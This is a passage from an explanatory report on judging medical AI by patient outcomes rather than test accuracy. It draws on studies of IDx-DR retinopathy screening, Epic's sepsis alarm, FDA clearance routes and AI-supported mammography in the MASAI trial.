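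Even AI screening prevents only about 6% of the vision loss that would occur with no screening, mainly because only about a quarter of patients follow the treatment they are offered. If all of them did, vision loss with AI screening would fall from 1,535 to 1,167 per 100,000. More effective treatments would prevent only 25 to 28 further cases per 100,000, and even a perfectly accurate test would help only if patients took their treatment.

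Channa and colleagues varied the inputs one at a time, and AI screening did better unless fewer than 8% of patients with a positive result attended follow-up, or treated patients lost their sight more often than untreated ones. The direction of the result is therefore fairly convincing, but its size is much less certain. The model is about adults, but its 95% figure for accepting AI screening comes from a study of young people with diabetes. Abràmoff, who was a director of the device's maker and an investor in it, is one of the model's four authors.

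The model also leaves out an important alternative, in which a doctor's office takes the photographs and sends them to a human reader elsewhere. This is as convenient for the patient as IDx-DR, except that the results take longer. Channa and colleagues did not include such programmes because they vary too much. Some of the 90 cases per 100,000 may therefore be a benefit of putting a camera in the doctor's office rather than of using software to read the photographs.

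A visit to a specialist can also reveal other diseases. In the trial, IDx-DR gave negative results to six people with a possible sign of glaucoma and 13 with changes that can indicate macular degeneration. It is not meant to detect either disease. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the six had glaucoma. CAREVL does not count any harm from these cases.

### Whether patients see the specialist

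Newer evidence partly supports the model's assumption about follow-up. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) combined six studies from the United States, Rwanda, Thailand and China. Patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend a referral after AI screening as under the usual arrangements (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). On average, attendance was 24 percentage points higher.

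The studies differed greatly, and Leigh and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as low. Some clinics that introduced AI also began phoning patients to book appointments or texting them reminders, which could raise attendance without any AI. The comparison groups also differed. In an American randomised trial with young people, 16 of the 25 referred after AI screening saw a specialist, compared with 18 of 83 in the other group. But the clinic had routinely referred all 83 before anyone had examined their eyes, so they had less reason to go than people who had just heard that a test found a problem.

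A randomised trial in Rwanda isolated the effect of faster results. AI graded every participant's pictures, and patients who needed a referral were told either immediately or three to five days later, after a human had also graded the pictures. Referral attendance was 51.5% among those told immediately and 39.6% among those who waited. Faster results therefore seem to increase attendance, though an immediately available human grader could provide the same benefit.

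Attendance after AI screening in the three American studies was 64%, 55% and 36%, all below the 75% in CAREVL. At 36% attendance, the 62% in the table above would fall to about 30%. That is still many times the figure for specialist screening, so the conclusion from the model still holds, but the benefit is smaller.

### Counting the people nobody tests

Ordinary sensitivity covers only the people who take the test. Abràmoff and colleagues also use a measure called population achieved sensitivity, which is the share of all cases in a population that a system finds, including cases among people who never take the test. If the disease is equally common among people with and without access to the system, the formula is approximately:

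population achieved sensitivity = sensitivity × access × diagnosability

Access is the share of the population that the system reaches, and diagnosability is the share of tested people for whom it can produce a result. A perfect test that reaches 20% of patients finds 20% of cases. At the same level of access, IDx-DR would find about 17%, given its sensitivity of 87.2% and diagnosability of 96.1% (0.872 × 0.961 × 0.20). Making the test perfect would raise the share of cases found by three percentage points, while doubling access would raise it by 17.

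The formula explains why the company developed the handheld version. Its sensitivity per patient was 81.5%, compared with 87.2% for the original, and it produced a result for 95.8% of patients instead of 96.1%. The break-even point is where the two versions find equal numbers of cases:

(0.872 × 0.961) ÷ (0.815 × 0.958) = 1.07

If the handheld version reaches at least 7% more people, it will find more cases despite being less sensitive. A rule that allowed no loss of sensitivity would keep it off the market, even if it found more cases overall. Abràmoff and colleagues expect it to exceed 7% easily, because clinics already own thousands of the cameras. But those clinics bought them for use with human readers, so they might not adopt the AI.

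This measure includes exposure, but it falls short of a population outcome because it counts cases found, whether or not the patients receive treatment. It also leaves out false alarms, which the handheld version gave to 18% of people without the disease, compared with 9% for the original. It counts every case equally, regardless of severity. The handheld version missed 14 of 60 eyes with sight-threatening disease, although Abràmoff and colleagues say that none of the 14 needed immediate treatment. Digital Diagnostics, formerly IDx, paid for this study too.

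### Approval by equivalence

IDx-DR had no predecessor, so the FDA reviewed it through the De Novo route, which requires the maker to show that a new kind of device is safe and effective. Most devices take an easier route, the 510(k) procedure, which requires the maker to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy* explains that the IDx-DR decision let similar products use this easier route, with IDx-DR as the device for comparison. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* lists three FDA-cleared systems for this disease, including IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore.

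*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by 2023. Of these, 668 went through the 510(k) route, 20 through De Novo, and three through premarket approval, the strictest route, which requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness.

Makers who use the 510(k) route often test their products on patient data, but they don't always have to. Among AI devices for orthopaedic surgery, 69% were tested on existing patient records and 9% in a formal clinical trial, according to *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*. The makers of the remaining 23% reported no clinical testing and relied on similarity to an earlier device.

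Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that this procedure passes gaps in evidence from one generation of devices to the next. They found outcome trials for only three of 1,357 AI devices. Small losses of accuracy could accumulate in the same way. If regulators treated a device as equivalent when its sensitivity was at most three percentage points lower than its predecessor's, sensitivity could fall from 87% to 78% over three generations. A fixed minimum limits the total loss. The handheld version of IDx-DR had to meet the same minimums as the original, 75% for sensitivity and 77.5% for specificity, however close it came to the original's performance.

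Most existing trials also use the per-decision approach. Of the 34 that Abulibdeh and colleagues found, 28 used diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure as their main endpoint. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the authorised devices but only three of the trials.

### The case for approving on accuracy

The main argument for the FDA's approach is that outcome trials can be impractically large. The CAREVL model predicts that AI screening would reduce vision loss from 1,625 to 1,535 cases per 100,000 people over five years. By the standard sample-size formula, a trial would need about 300,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The accuracy trial enrolled 900 people in seven months. If the model is roughly right, a regulator who had insisted in 2018 on proof that the device prevents vision loss would still be waiting,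 and some patients would have lost vision that screening could have saved.

Outcome trials are also a poor fit for software because the company may replace the version being tested before the trial ends. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge this and propose tests on stored data before clearance, a study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and an outcome trial with at least 2,000 patients afterwards, so approval would not have to wait for the outcomes. But 2,000 patients would be far too few to measure an effect on blindness in this case. With 1,000 patients in each group, CAREVL predicts 16 cases of vision loss in one and 15 in the other.

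Accuracy is also better evidence of benefit for some diseases than for others. Doctors already know from earlier trials that treating retinopathy preserves sight, so a test's ability to find it early is evidence that the test will help patients. Abràmoff and colleagues point out that the grading scale in their trials predicts outcomes for untreated patients. About 18.5% of those at or above the cut-off for a positive result develop the most advanced form within three years, compared with at most 1.8% of those below it. Galleri had no such support, because researchers did not know whether finding those cancers earlier would reduce late-stage disease. Within eye care, Abràmoff and colleagues see good evidence for early detection of retinopathy but not yet of glaucoma or macular degeneration.

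This defence works for IDx-DR but does not justify clearing all medical AI on accuracy. It holds only if an effective treatment exists, the reference standard predicts harm, and patients reach the treatment. Regulators can check the first two conditions from earlier research, but the third depends on clinics and patients, and an accuracy trial provides almost no evidence about it. Outcome trials are sometimes feasible, as a large randomised trial in breast screening showed.

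### Checking devices after clearance

Accuracy can also change once a device is in use, as hospitals found with an alarm for sepsis. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledges that developers evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". It says that changes in patients, clinical practice and equipment may worsen performance. The agency asked companies and hospitals how they monitor devices, what prompts them to investigate and how they respond when performance declines. Comments closed on December 1, 2025. The document says it is for discussion only and does not propose policy.

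Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis of 950 AI devices in which 6% had a recall, nearly half of them within a year of clearance, which suggests that problems often appear early. But recalls depend on someone noticing a fault, and a clinic that uses IDx-DR will not normally learn about the cases the device misses, because patients with negative results are not due back for a year.

Most of the FDA's questions concern whether a device continues to work as intended. To learn whether patients benefit, a regulator could also ask for the share of flagged patients who see a specialist, the share of those whose disease the specialist confirms, and the share who start treatment. Clinics could collect these figures within months. Because earlier trials have established the value of treating retinopathy, the figures would show much more about saved sight than another measurement of sensitivity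 would. A trial comparing them would need fewer than 600,000 people.

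## A hospital sepsis alarm and changing patient populations

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment can save patients, but the early signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, also occur in many other illnesses. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American maker of electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model, which gives every hospital patient a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes. The software alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

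### The 2021 test in Michigan

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared the scores with patient outcomes in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. They counted an alert whenever the score reached 6.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

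The alarm had a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a precision of 12%. It flagged 18% of patients, and staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors had often already noticed the sepsis. Only 183 flagged patients had sepsis and did not get antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to check 38 to find one whom the alarm could have helped.

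The researchers also measured how well the score ranks patients. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and the Epic model reached 0.63. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* states that Epic had reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, and puts the average across outside studies at 0.65.

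Epic replied that the researchers had set the threshold too low. It also pointed to a study of 11,500 patients that linked the model to a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis, as Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports. But the alarm already missed two-thirds of cases, and a higher threshold would make it miss more without changing the AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold.

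Epic also defined sepsis using billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria that show when sepsis began. One of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong but called its definition imprecise, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Timing matters because even a correct alert is useless if the doctor has already started treatment. The original model used antibiotic orders as an input, so a score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection.

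### Alerts when COVID-19 arrived

In April 2020, the University of Michigan switched off the alerts after nurses reported that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later counted alerts across four health systems, using a threshold of 6 at every hospital. Three weeks before their first COVID-19 cases, the hospitals had 10,159 patients on an average day, and the alarm flagged 953 of them, or 9%. Three weeks after, they had 6,634 patients on an average day, but the alarm flagged 1,363, or 21%.

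Part of the change arose because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left patients who were sicker on average. If the hospitals had only lost 3,525 patients who never triggered the alarm, the flagged share would have risen to 14% and the number of alerts would have stayed at 953 a day. The extra 410 alerts a day came from a change in the patients who were there. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so it is not known how many of the extra alerts were false. They point out that even correct alerts can disrupt care when staff are short of time, and that the hospitals' responses to alerts, which were designed for bacterial sepsis, may not suit COVID-19.

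### Base-rate shift and case-mix shift

The number of alerts could have risen because of a base-rate shift, in which sepsis becomes more common but sensitivity and specificity stay the same. It could also have risen because of a case-mix shift, in which the hospital sees different kinds of patients and sensitivity and specificity change as a result. For example, a patient with COVID-19 may have the fever and rapid breathing of someone with bacterial sepsis, so specificity would fall even if sepsis were no more common.

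A rough calculation can test whether a base-rate shift is enough to explain the rise. The share of patients flagged is:

share flagged = b × sensitivity + (1 − b) × (1 − specificity)

If 7% of patients had sepsis before the pandemic and the alarm's sensitivity was 33%, as in the Michigan test, it must have flagged 7.6% of patients without sepsis to flag 9.4% of all patients. If both rates stayed fixed, the flagged share would reach 20.5% only when 51% of patients had sepsis, which is implausible. However, the Michigan figure covers whole hospital stays, and sensitivity on a single day could be different. If sensitivity were 80%, 22% of patients would need to have sepsis, which is less far-fetched if severe COVID-19 itself counts as sepsis. A change in the mix of patients probably contributed to the rise in alerts, but we cannot prove it from the alert counts.

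Better evidence of case-mix shift comes from nine hospitals where researchers measured the model's accuracy. The model performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. If sensitivity and specificity had been the same at every hospital, the alarm's precision would have been higher where sepsis was more common.

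After a base-rate shift, a hospital can calculate the new precision from old test results and adjust the threshold. If the case mix has shifted, however, the old sensitivity and specificity no longer apply, so someone has to find out which of the new patients have sepsis.

### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a set of decision trees trained on local patients using a clinical definition of sepsis. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

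In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. For each system, they chose the threshold that gave a sensitivity of 60%.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
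| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better than the original at every site. The original's precision at the same sensitivity was between 7% and 14%.

The table shows both kinds of difference between populations. MetroHealth, a public-service hospital in Cleveland, had the highest AUROC but lower precision than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. If MetroHealth had Oregon's base rate but kept its own sensitivity and specificity, its precision would be about 50%. Case mix probably explains much of the variation in specificity. Michigan and Oregon treat more complicated patients, who more often develop sepsis after several days in hospital, and the model is probably better at detecting sepsis that patients already have when they arrive.

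The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. The software cannot make reliable predictions in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded people who developed sepsis during that hour before the result was available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan, and counting them as missed would reduce sensitivity there from 60% to 42%.

The alarm's accuracy is hard to measure in a working hospital because its alerts can affect which patients are recorded as having sepsis. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both, so a false alarm can be counted as correct. This effect was probably small, since recorded sepsis rates did not rise after the new version was introduced. But the hospitals had already been using the old version, and its alerts may have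 raised the earlier rates too.

Since each hospital trains the model on its own patients, a good result at one hospital is weak evidence that the model will work well at another. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend that every hospital run its own test. A per-decision standard for this software would need to require the same, or at least specify which hospitals a result applies to.

### Alert fatigue

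The precision figures in the table count each patient once, but the software recalculates scores every 15 minutes and can raise many alerts for the same person. Staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for every sepsis case that began within the next 12 hours. Blocking repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but does not make the remaining ones more accurate.

Staff who receive mostly false alarms may start to ignore all alarms, a problem called alert fatigue. The expected-harm formula assumes that each false alarm does the same harm, however many there are. But a false alarm can also make staff less likely to respond to the next true one. If they respond to half of all alerts, an alarm with a sensitivity of 60% leads to action in 30% of sepsis cases.

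### Net benefit and decision curves

Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed a way to include the cost of false alarms in 2006. Their measure, net benefit, starts from the risk at which a clinician would act, called p:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives and n the number of patients. The fraction p/(1 − p) depends on p, the risk at which the clinician chooses to act. A clinician with a threshold of 10% is undecided about treating at that risk, where one patient in ten has the disease. The benefit of treating that patient must equal the harm of treating the other nine unnecessarily, so each false positive counts for 1/9 of a true positive. This weight is another way to express an error-cost ratio.

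Suppose two models each flag patients whose estimated risk of sepsis is at least 10%. Of 1,000 patients, 70 have sepsis. Model A underestimates the risk, so it flags few patients.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 21 | 56 |
| Misses | 49 | 14 |
| False positives | 19 | 140 |
| Accuracy | 93.2% | 84.6% |
| Net benefit | 0.019 | 0.040 |

Model A is more accurate than model B but has less than half the net benefit. Model A's net benefit is 21/1,000 − (19/1,000) × 1/9, or 0.019, and model B's is 56/1,000 − (140/1,000) × 1/9, or 0.040. The difference is equivalent to about 22 more true positives per 1,000 patients with no more false alarms. Flagging nobody would give an accuracy of 93% and a net benefit of zero, and flagging everyone would give a net benefit of −0.033.

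The choice between the models depends on p. If their alerts stayed the same, a clinician who would act only at a risk above 22% should prefer model A. No single value of p is correct, because a quick look at a patient's chart is worthwhile at a much lower risk than a course of strong antibiotics. A decision curve therefore plots net benefit across a range of values of p, alongside the results of treating everyone and treating nobody.

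Applying the formula to the 2021 Michigan results shows that, at the threshold the researchers tested, the alarm did better than both checking everyone and checking nobody only if p was between 5.4% and 12.1%. Counting only the 183 patients whose treatment was late lowers the upper limit to 2.6%. This calculation is closer to a population-outcome standard because it doesn't credit the alarm with cases that doctors would have treated promptly anyway. But it still assumes that staff respond to every alert and that their response helps.

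### Effects on treatment and deaths

Randomised trials have not settled whether sepsis alarms save lives. *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* (Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck, 2025) combined seven trials with 3,409 sepsis patients in total. The odds of death were 16% lower with an alarm, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 40% lower to 18% higher. Patients received antibiotics about five minutes sooner on average, a difference that could also be due to chance.

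SCREEN, a much larger trial, had a more favourable but puzzling result. Groups of wards in five Saudi hospitals switched on an alarm in random order. The alarm used a simple rule instead of a trained model, and alerted staff when a patient had at least two of three warning signs in breathing, blood pressure and mental state. Critical Care Reviews' *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* reports that 3.2% of patients died in hospital within 90 days with the alarm and 3.1% without it. After statistical adjustment, however, the risk of death was 15% lower with the alarm (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%).

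Adjustment was necessary because the trial ran from 2019 to 2021, and the patients changed as more wards switched on the alarm. About 12% of patients in the alarm group had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5% in the other group. The benefit therefore depends on whether the statistical model corrected properly for the change in patients. Staff did respond to the alerts. Within 12 hours, 14.4% of flagged patients received intravenous fluids, compared with 6.8% when the alerts were hidden. But the alarm group had more emergency resuscitation calls, new dialysis treatment and infections with *C. difficile*, a gut bacterium that often spreads after antibiotic use.

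A trained model had no visible effect in four American emergency departments for children. In *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025), 39.0% of children with suspected sepsis received antibiotics and fluids within an hour when doctors saw the model's predictions, compared with 38.9% when doctors didn't see them. The number of children who developed shock did not clearly differ either, although the trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Doctors found the system valuable, and the departments were still using it six months after the trial.

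Alarms seem to work better in some other hospitals. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised study of 598 emergency patients in which an alarm also notified a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent more days alive and out of hospital. The pharmacist may have mattered as much as the software, because a specific person was responsible for acting on the alert. In a Thai trial, the share of patients treated within an hour rose from 60% to 68%.

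Reviews that include non-randomised studies tend to find larger benefits. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alarms. Comparisons of hospitals before and after they install an alarm can also pick up the effects of other improvements in care. *Digital innovation in healthcare* tried to correct for this using records of 718,000 patients in England. The unadjusted figures showed a fall in deaths at every hospital group. After adjustment for existing trends, the fall was statistically significant in two of the three groups that had introduced sepsis screening.

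These results do not show whether Epic's current model saves lives. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths, and they call for research that does.

### Whether a sepsis alarm needs approval in the United States

Congress exempted some medical software from device regulation in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. To qualify, software has to meet four conditions:

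- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It works with ordinary medical information, such as test results and patient records.
- It supports a health professional's decision without directing it.
- It lets the professional review the reasons for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA's guidance of January 29, 2026 gives an alarm for sepsis or stroke as an example of software that remains a medical device. Such an alarm provides a specific diagnosis and supports an urgent decision, so the professional has too little time to review the basis for the alarm. The agency also warns that people rely more on automated advice when they have to act quickly. Similarly, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that predicts future heart problems from well-established information, unless the prediction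 covers only the next 24 hours.

An earlier version of the guidance came out on January 6, and the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to cut unnecessary regulation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that that version kept many existing policies and was not a fundamental shift towards deregulation.

In the FDA's view, a company that wants to sell a sepsis alarm must follow the rules for medical devices. On April 30, 2026, the agency cleared Bayesian Health's alarm through the 510(k) route, according to the FDA's *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* (2026). The company calls it the first cleared AI device that detects sepsis before a clinician suspects it, as CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* reports. But the guidance is not legally binding, and its example describes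 a type of software, not a named product, so it does not settle what the FDA will do about alarms that hospitals already use.

The exemption depends on what the software does and how much time the doctor has, not on its error rate or the number of patients exposed. A program that suggests treatments for a chronic disease and meets the four conditions could reach millions of people without FDA review, while a sepsis alarm used in one small hospital would still count as a device.

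## Breast cancer screening and a trial that measured outcomes

Software for reading mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer, went on sale in the United States 20 years before Epic's sepsis alarm. The first generation did well in tests but brought no measurable benefit in ordinary clinics. Researchers in Sweden tested a newer system in a randomised trial that counted the cancers missed at screening. That count is a closer measure of harm than the accuracy figures used for most approvals.

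### The first generation of detection software

The FDA approved R2 Technology's ImageChecker in June 1998. The radiologist read each mammogram first, then switched on the software, looked at the spots it marked as suspicious and decided whether to call the woman back for more tests. According to the FDA (1998), radiologists in the maker's studies found about 80 of every 100 cancers without the software and almost 88 with it.

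*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reports a later test reading of this kind, in which 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms, 31 of them from women whose cancer was found after a negative result. The radiologists identified 32.2% of the cancers without CAD software and 42.1% with it. They also called back more of the healthy women with the software, 23.9% instead of 16.9%, which amounts to two extra false alarms for each extra cancer found.

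But a quarter of the women in that test had cancer. In ordinary screening about five in 1,000 do, and the same changes in sensitivity and specificity would cause about 140 extra false alarms for each extra cancer detected.

Early experience in clinics was similar. Seven American facilities adopted ImageChecker between 1998 and 2002.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
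| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

The rise in sensitivity could be due to chance, because only 156 women screened with the software had cancer, but the fall in specificity was too large to be due to chance. Researchers estimated that radiologists using the software would call back about 157 more women for each additional cancer they found.

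Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, raised its payment for computer-aided detection software in 2002. Radiologists used the software for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001, but for 74% of those in the Medicare population by 2008. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports these figures and compares 495,818 mammograms that radiologists read using such software between 2003 and 2009 with 129,807 that they read without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, while specificity was 91.6% with it and 91.4% without. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way.

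The study was not randomised, and some radiologists may have used the software mainly for difficult cases. But Lehman and colleagues found no benefit in any group of women they studied, and they estimated that the software cost more than $400 million a year.

### Why the software helped in tests but not in clinics

One reason is the number of false marks. Lehman and colleagues consider the most optimistic case, in which the software helps radiologists find one extra cancer per 1,000 women. It would also put between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks on those women's mammograms, and radiologists would have to dismiss these while still recognising the mark on the extra cancer.

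Radiologists may also read less carefully when they expect the software to catch what they miss. In an earlier experiment that Lehman and colleagues cite, radiologists were less likely to report certain visible tumours if the software had not marked them. Among 107 radiologists who read both with and without the software, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup. If it is real, the radiologists must have changed how they read, because reading as carefully as before and then only adding findings from the marks could not lower sensitivity.

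Test conditions change radiologists' behaviour too. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had three radiologists reread 758 old Swedish mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. The radiologists read them first without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with a modern commercial AI system whose threshold was set for ordinary screening.

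| | Original screening | Test without AI | Test with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61% | 81% | 75% | 69% |
| Specificity | 98% | 67% | 86% | 96% |

The radiologists did not know how many of the women had cancer, but Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually noticed that many did and became more willing to call women back. Some of the difference may instead be because the original radiologists could also see each woman's biopsy history and any symptoms she had reported. When the radiologists used AI, their results moved towards those of the AI alone.

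A test reading can show even the wrong direction for AI's effect on radiologists' performance. Judging by the two test columns alone, AI makes radiologists miss more cancers. But in ordinary screening the radiologists' sensitivity was 61%, so moving towards the AI's 69% might have helped them find more.

### Interval cancers and overdiagnosis

An interval cancer is a cancer diagnosed between a negative screening result and the next scheduled screening, usually because the woman has noticed symptoms. About 30% of cancers in screened women are interval cancers, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. Some grew quickly after the screening, some were present but invisible on the mammogram, and radiologists overlooked others. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening, and the patients have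 worse outcomes.

The number of interval cancers is a better guide to harm than the number of cancers found at screening, because screening also finds some cancers that grow too slowly to ever cause symptoms. Finding these cancers is called overdiagnosis, and it exposes women to surgery and drugs they do not need. Software that found only these cancers would raise a programme's detection count without helping anyone or reducing the number of interval cancers.

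The first generation of software may have had this problem. At the seven facilities, the share of detected cancers still confined to the milk ducts rose from 28% to 37%. These cancers are much less dangerous than invasive ones, and many might never become invasive.

The interval cancer rate is still a surrogate for the outcome researchers care about, death from breast cancer. Kristina Lång, who led the Swedish trial, called it "a very good surrogate measure" in Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'*. But researchers cannot tell from it how many lives a given reduction saves.

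### The MASAI trial

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 to regular screening, and two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The country is short of radiologists, so researchers wanted to know whether AI could safely take over part of the work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to either the usual double reading or AI-supported reading (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). They later excluded 19 women from the analysis.

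The software, Transpara, scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

This reduced the number of readings by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. In a Norwegian study, the same version of the software gave about 10% of mammograms a score of 10. If two radiologists read those mammograms and one reads the rest, the average is 1.1 readings per mammogram instead of 2, a reduction of 45%.

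The table combines results from Gommers and colleagues and from Lund University with detection rates from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by European experts.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
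| Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | 80.5% (76.4–84.2%) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3%) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The sensitivities look low next to the American ones partly because the Swedish researchers counted cancers that appeared within two years of screening, while Lehman and colleagues stopped at one year.

### Non-inferior, but not shown to be superior

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is no more than a certain amount worse than the old one. The researchers choose that amount beforehand. In MASAI it was 20%, so the AI group's interval cancer rate had to be less than 1.20 times the rate with double reading, after allowing for chance.

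The measured ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported reading narrowly passed because 1.18 is below 1.20. Superiority would have required the whole interval to lie below 1.00. The interval is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the trial did not show that AI reduces them. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, quotes the researchers' statement that the study "was not powered to show superiority".

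Live Science described the trial as the first time AI had been shown to improve outcomes for breast cancer patients, but the interval cancer results do not establish this. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types, 43 compared with 59, but Gommers and colleagues describe this difference without formally testing it. A rough confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.49 to 1.08, so chance could explain this difference too.

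Non-inferiority may be enough for an overstretched screening programme, because reducing readings by 44% is valuable even if outcomes don't improve. The 20% margin is a judgement about how much risk that reduction is worth, much like an error-cost ratio. Given the interval cancer rate in the double-reading group, the margin would allow up to 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women.

The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence of benefit than it seems. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. The AI group had about 75 more cancers found at screening and 11 fewer interval cancers. If it had had 93 interval cancers, as the control group did, its sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%. Most of the improvement therefore came from finding more cancers at screening, some of which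 may have been overdiagnosed.

### What remains unknown after MASAI

The two years of follow-up do not show what would have happened to most of those 75 cancers without AI. Double reading might have found them at the next screening, or they might never have been detected. The European position paper treats the extra detections as a benefit rather than overdiagnosis, because most of these cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is encouraging but not conclusive, since a small invasive cancer can grow too slowly to cause harm.

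Later screening rounds would help explain the extra cancers found in the AI group. If that group then had fewer cancers than the other group, AI would mostly have found the extra ones earlier. If the gap remained, some were probably overdiagnosed. But many Swedish regions have already started using AI in screening, which may make this comparison harder.

The trial was also too short to measure deaths. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) notes that it took place at four sites in one country, with one AI system, one make of mammography machine, and radiologists of moderate to high experience. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, according to doctors in Hall's *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI* (2026). MASAI compared screening by AI and, in most cases, one radiologist with screening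 by two radiologists without AI, so it did not measure what an American clinic would gain by adding AI to its single reader.

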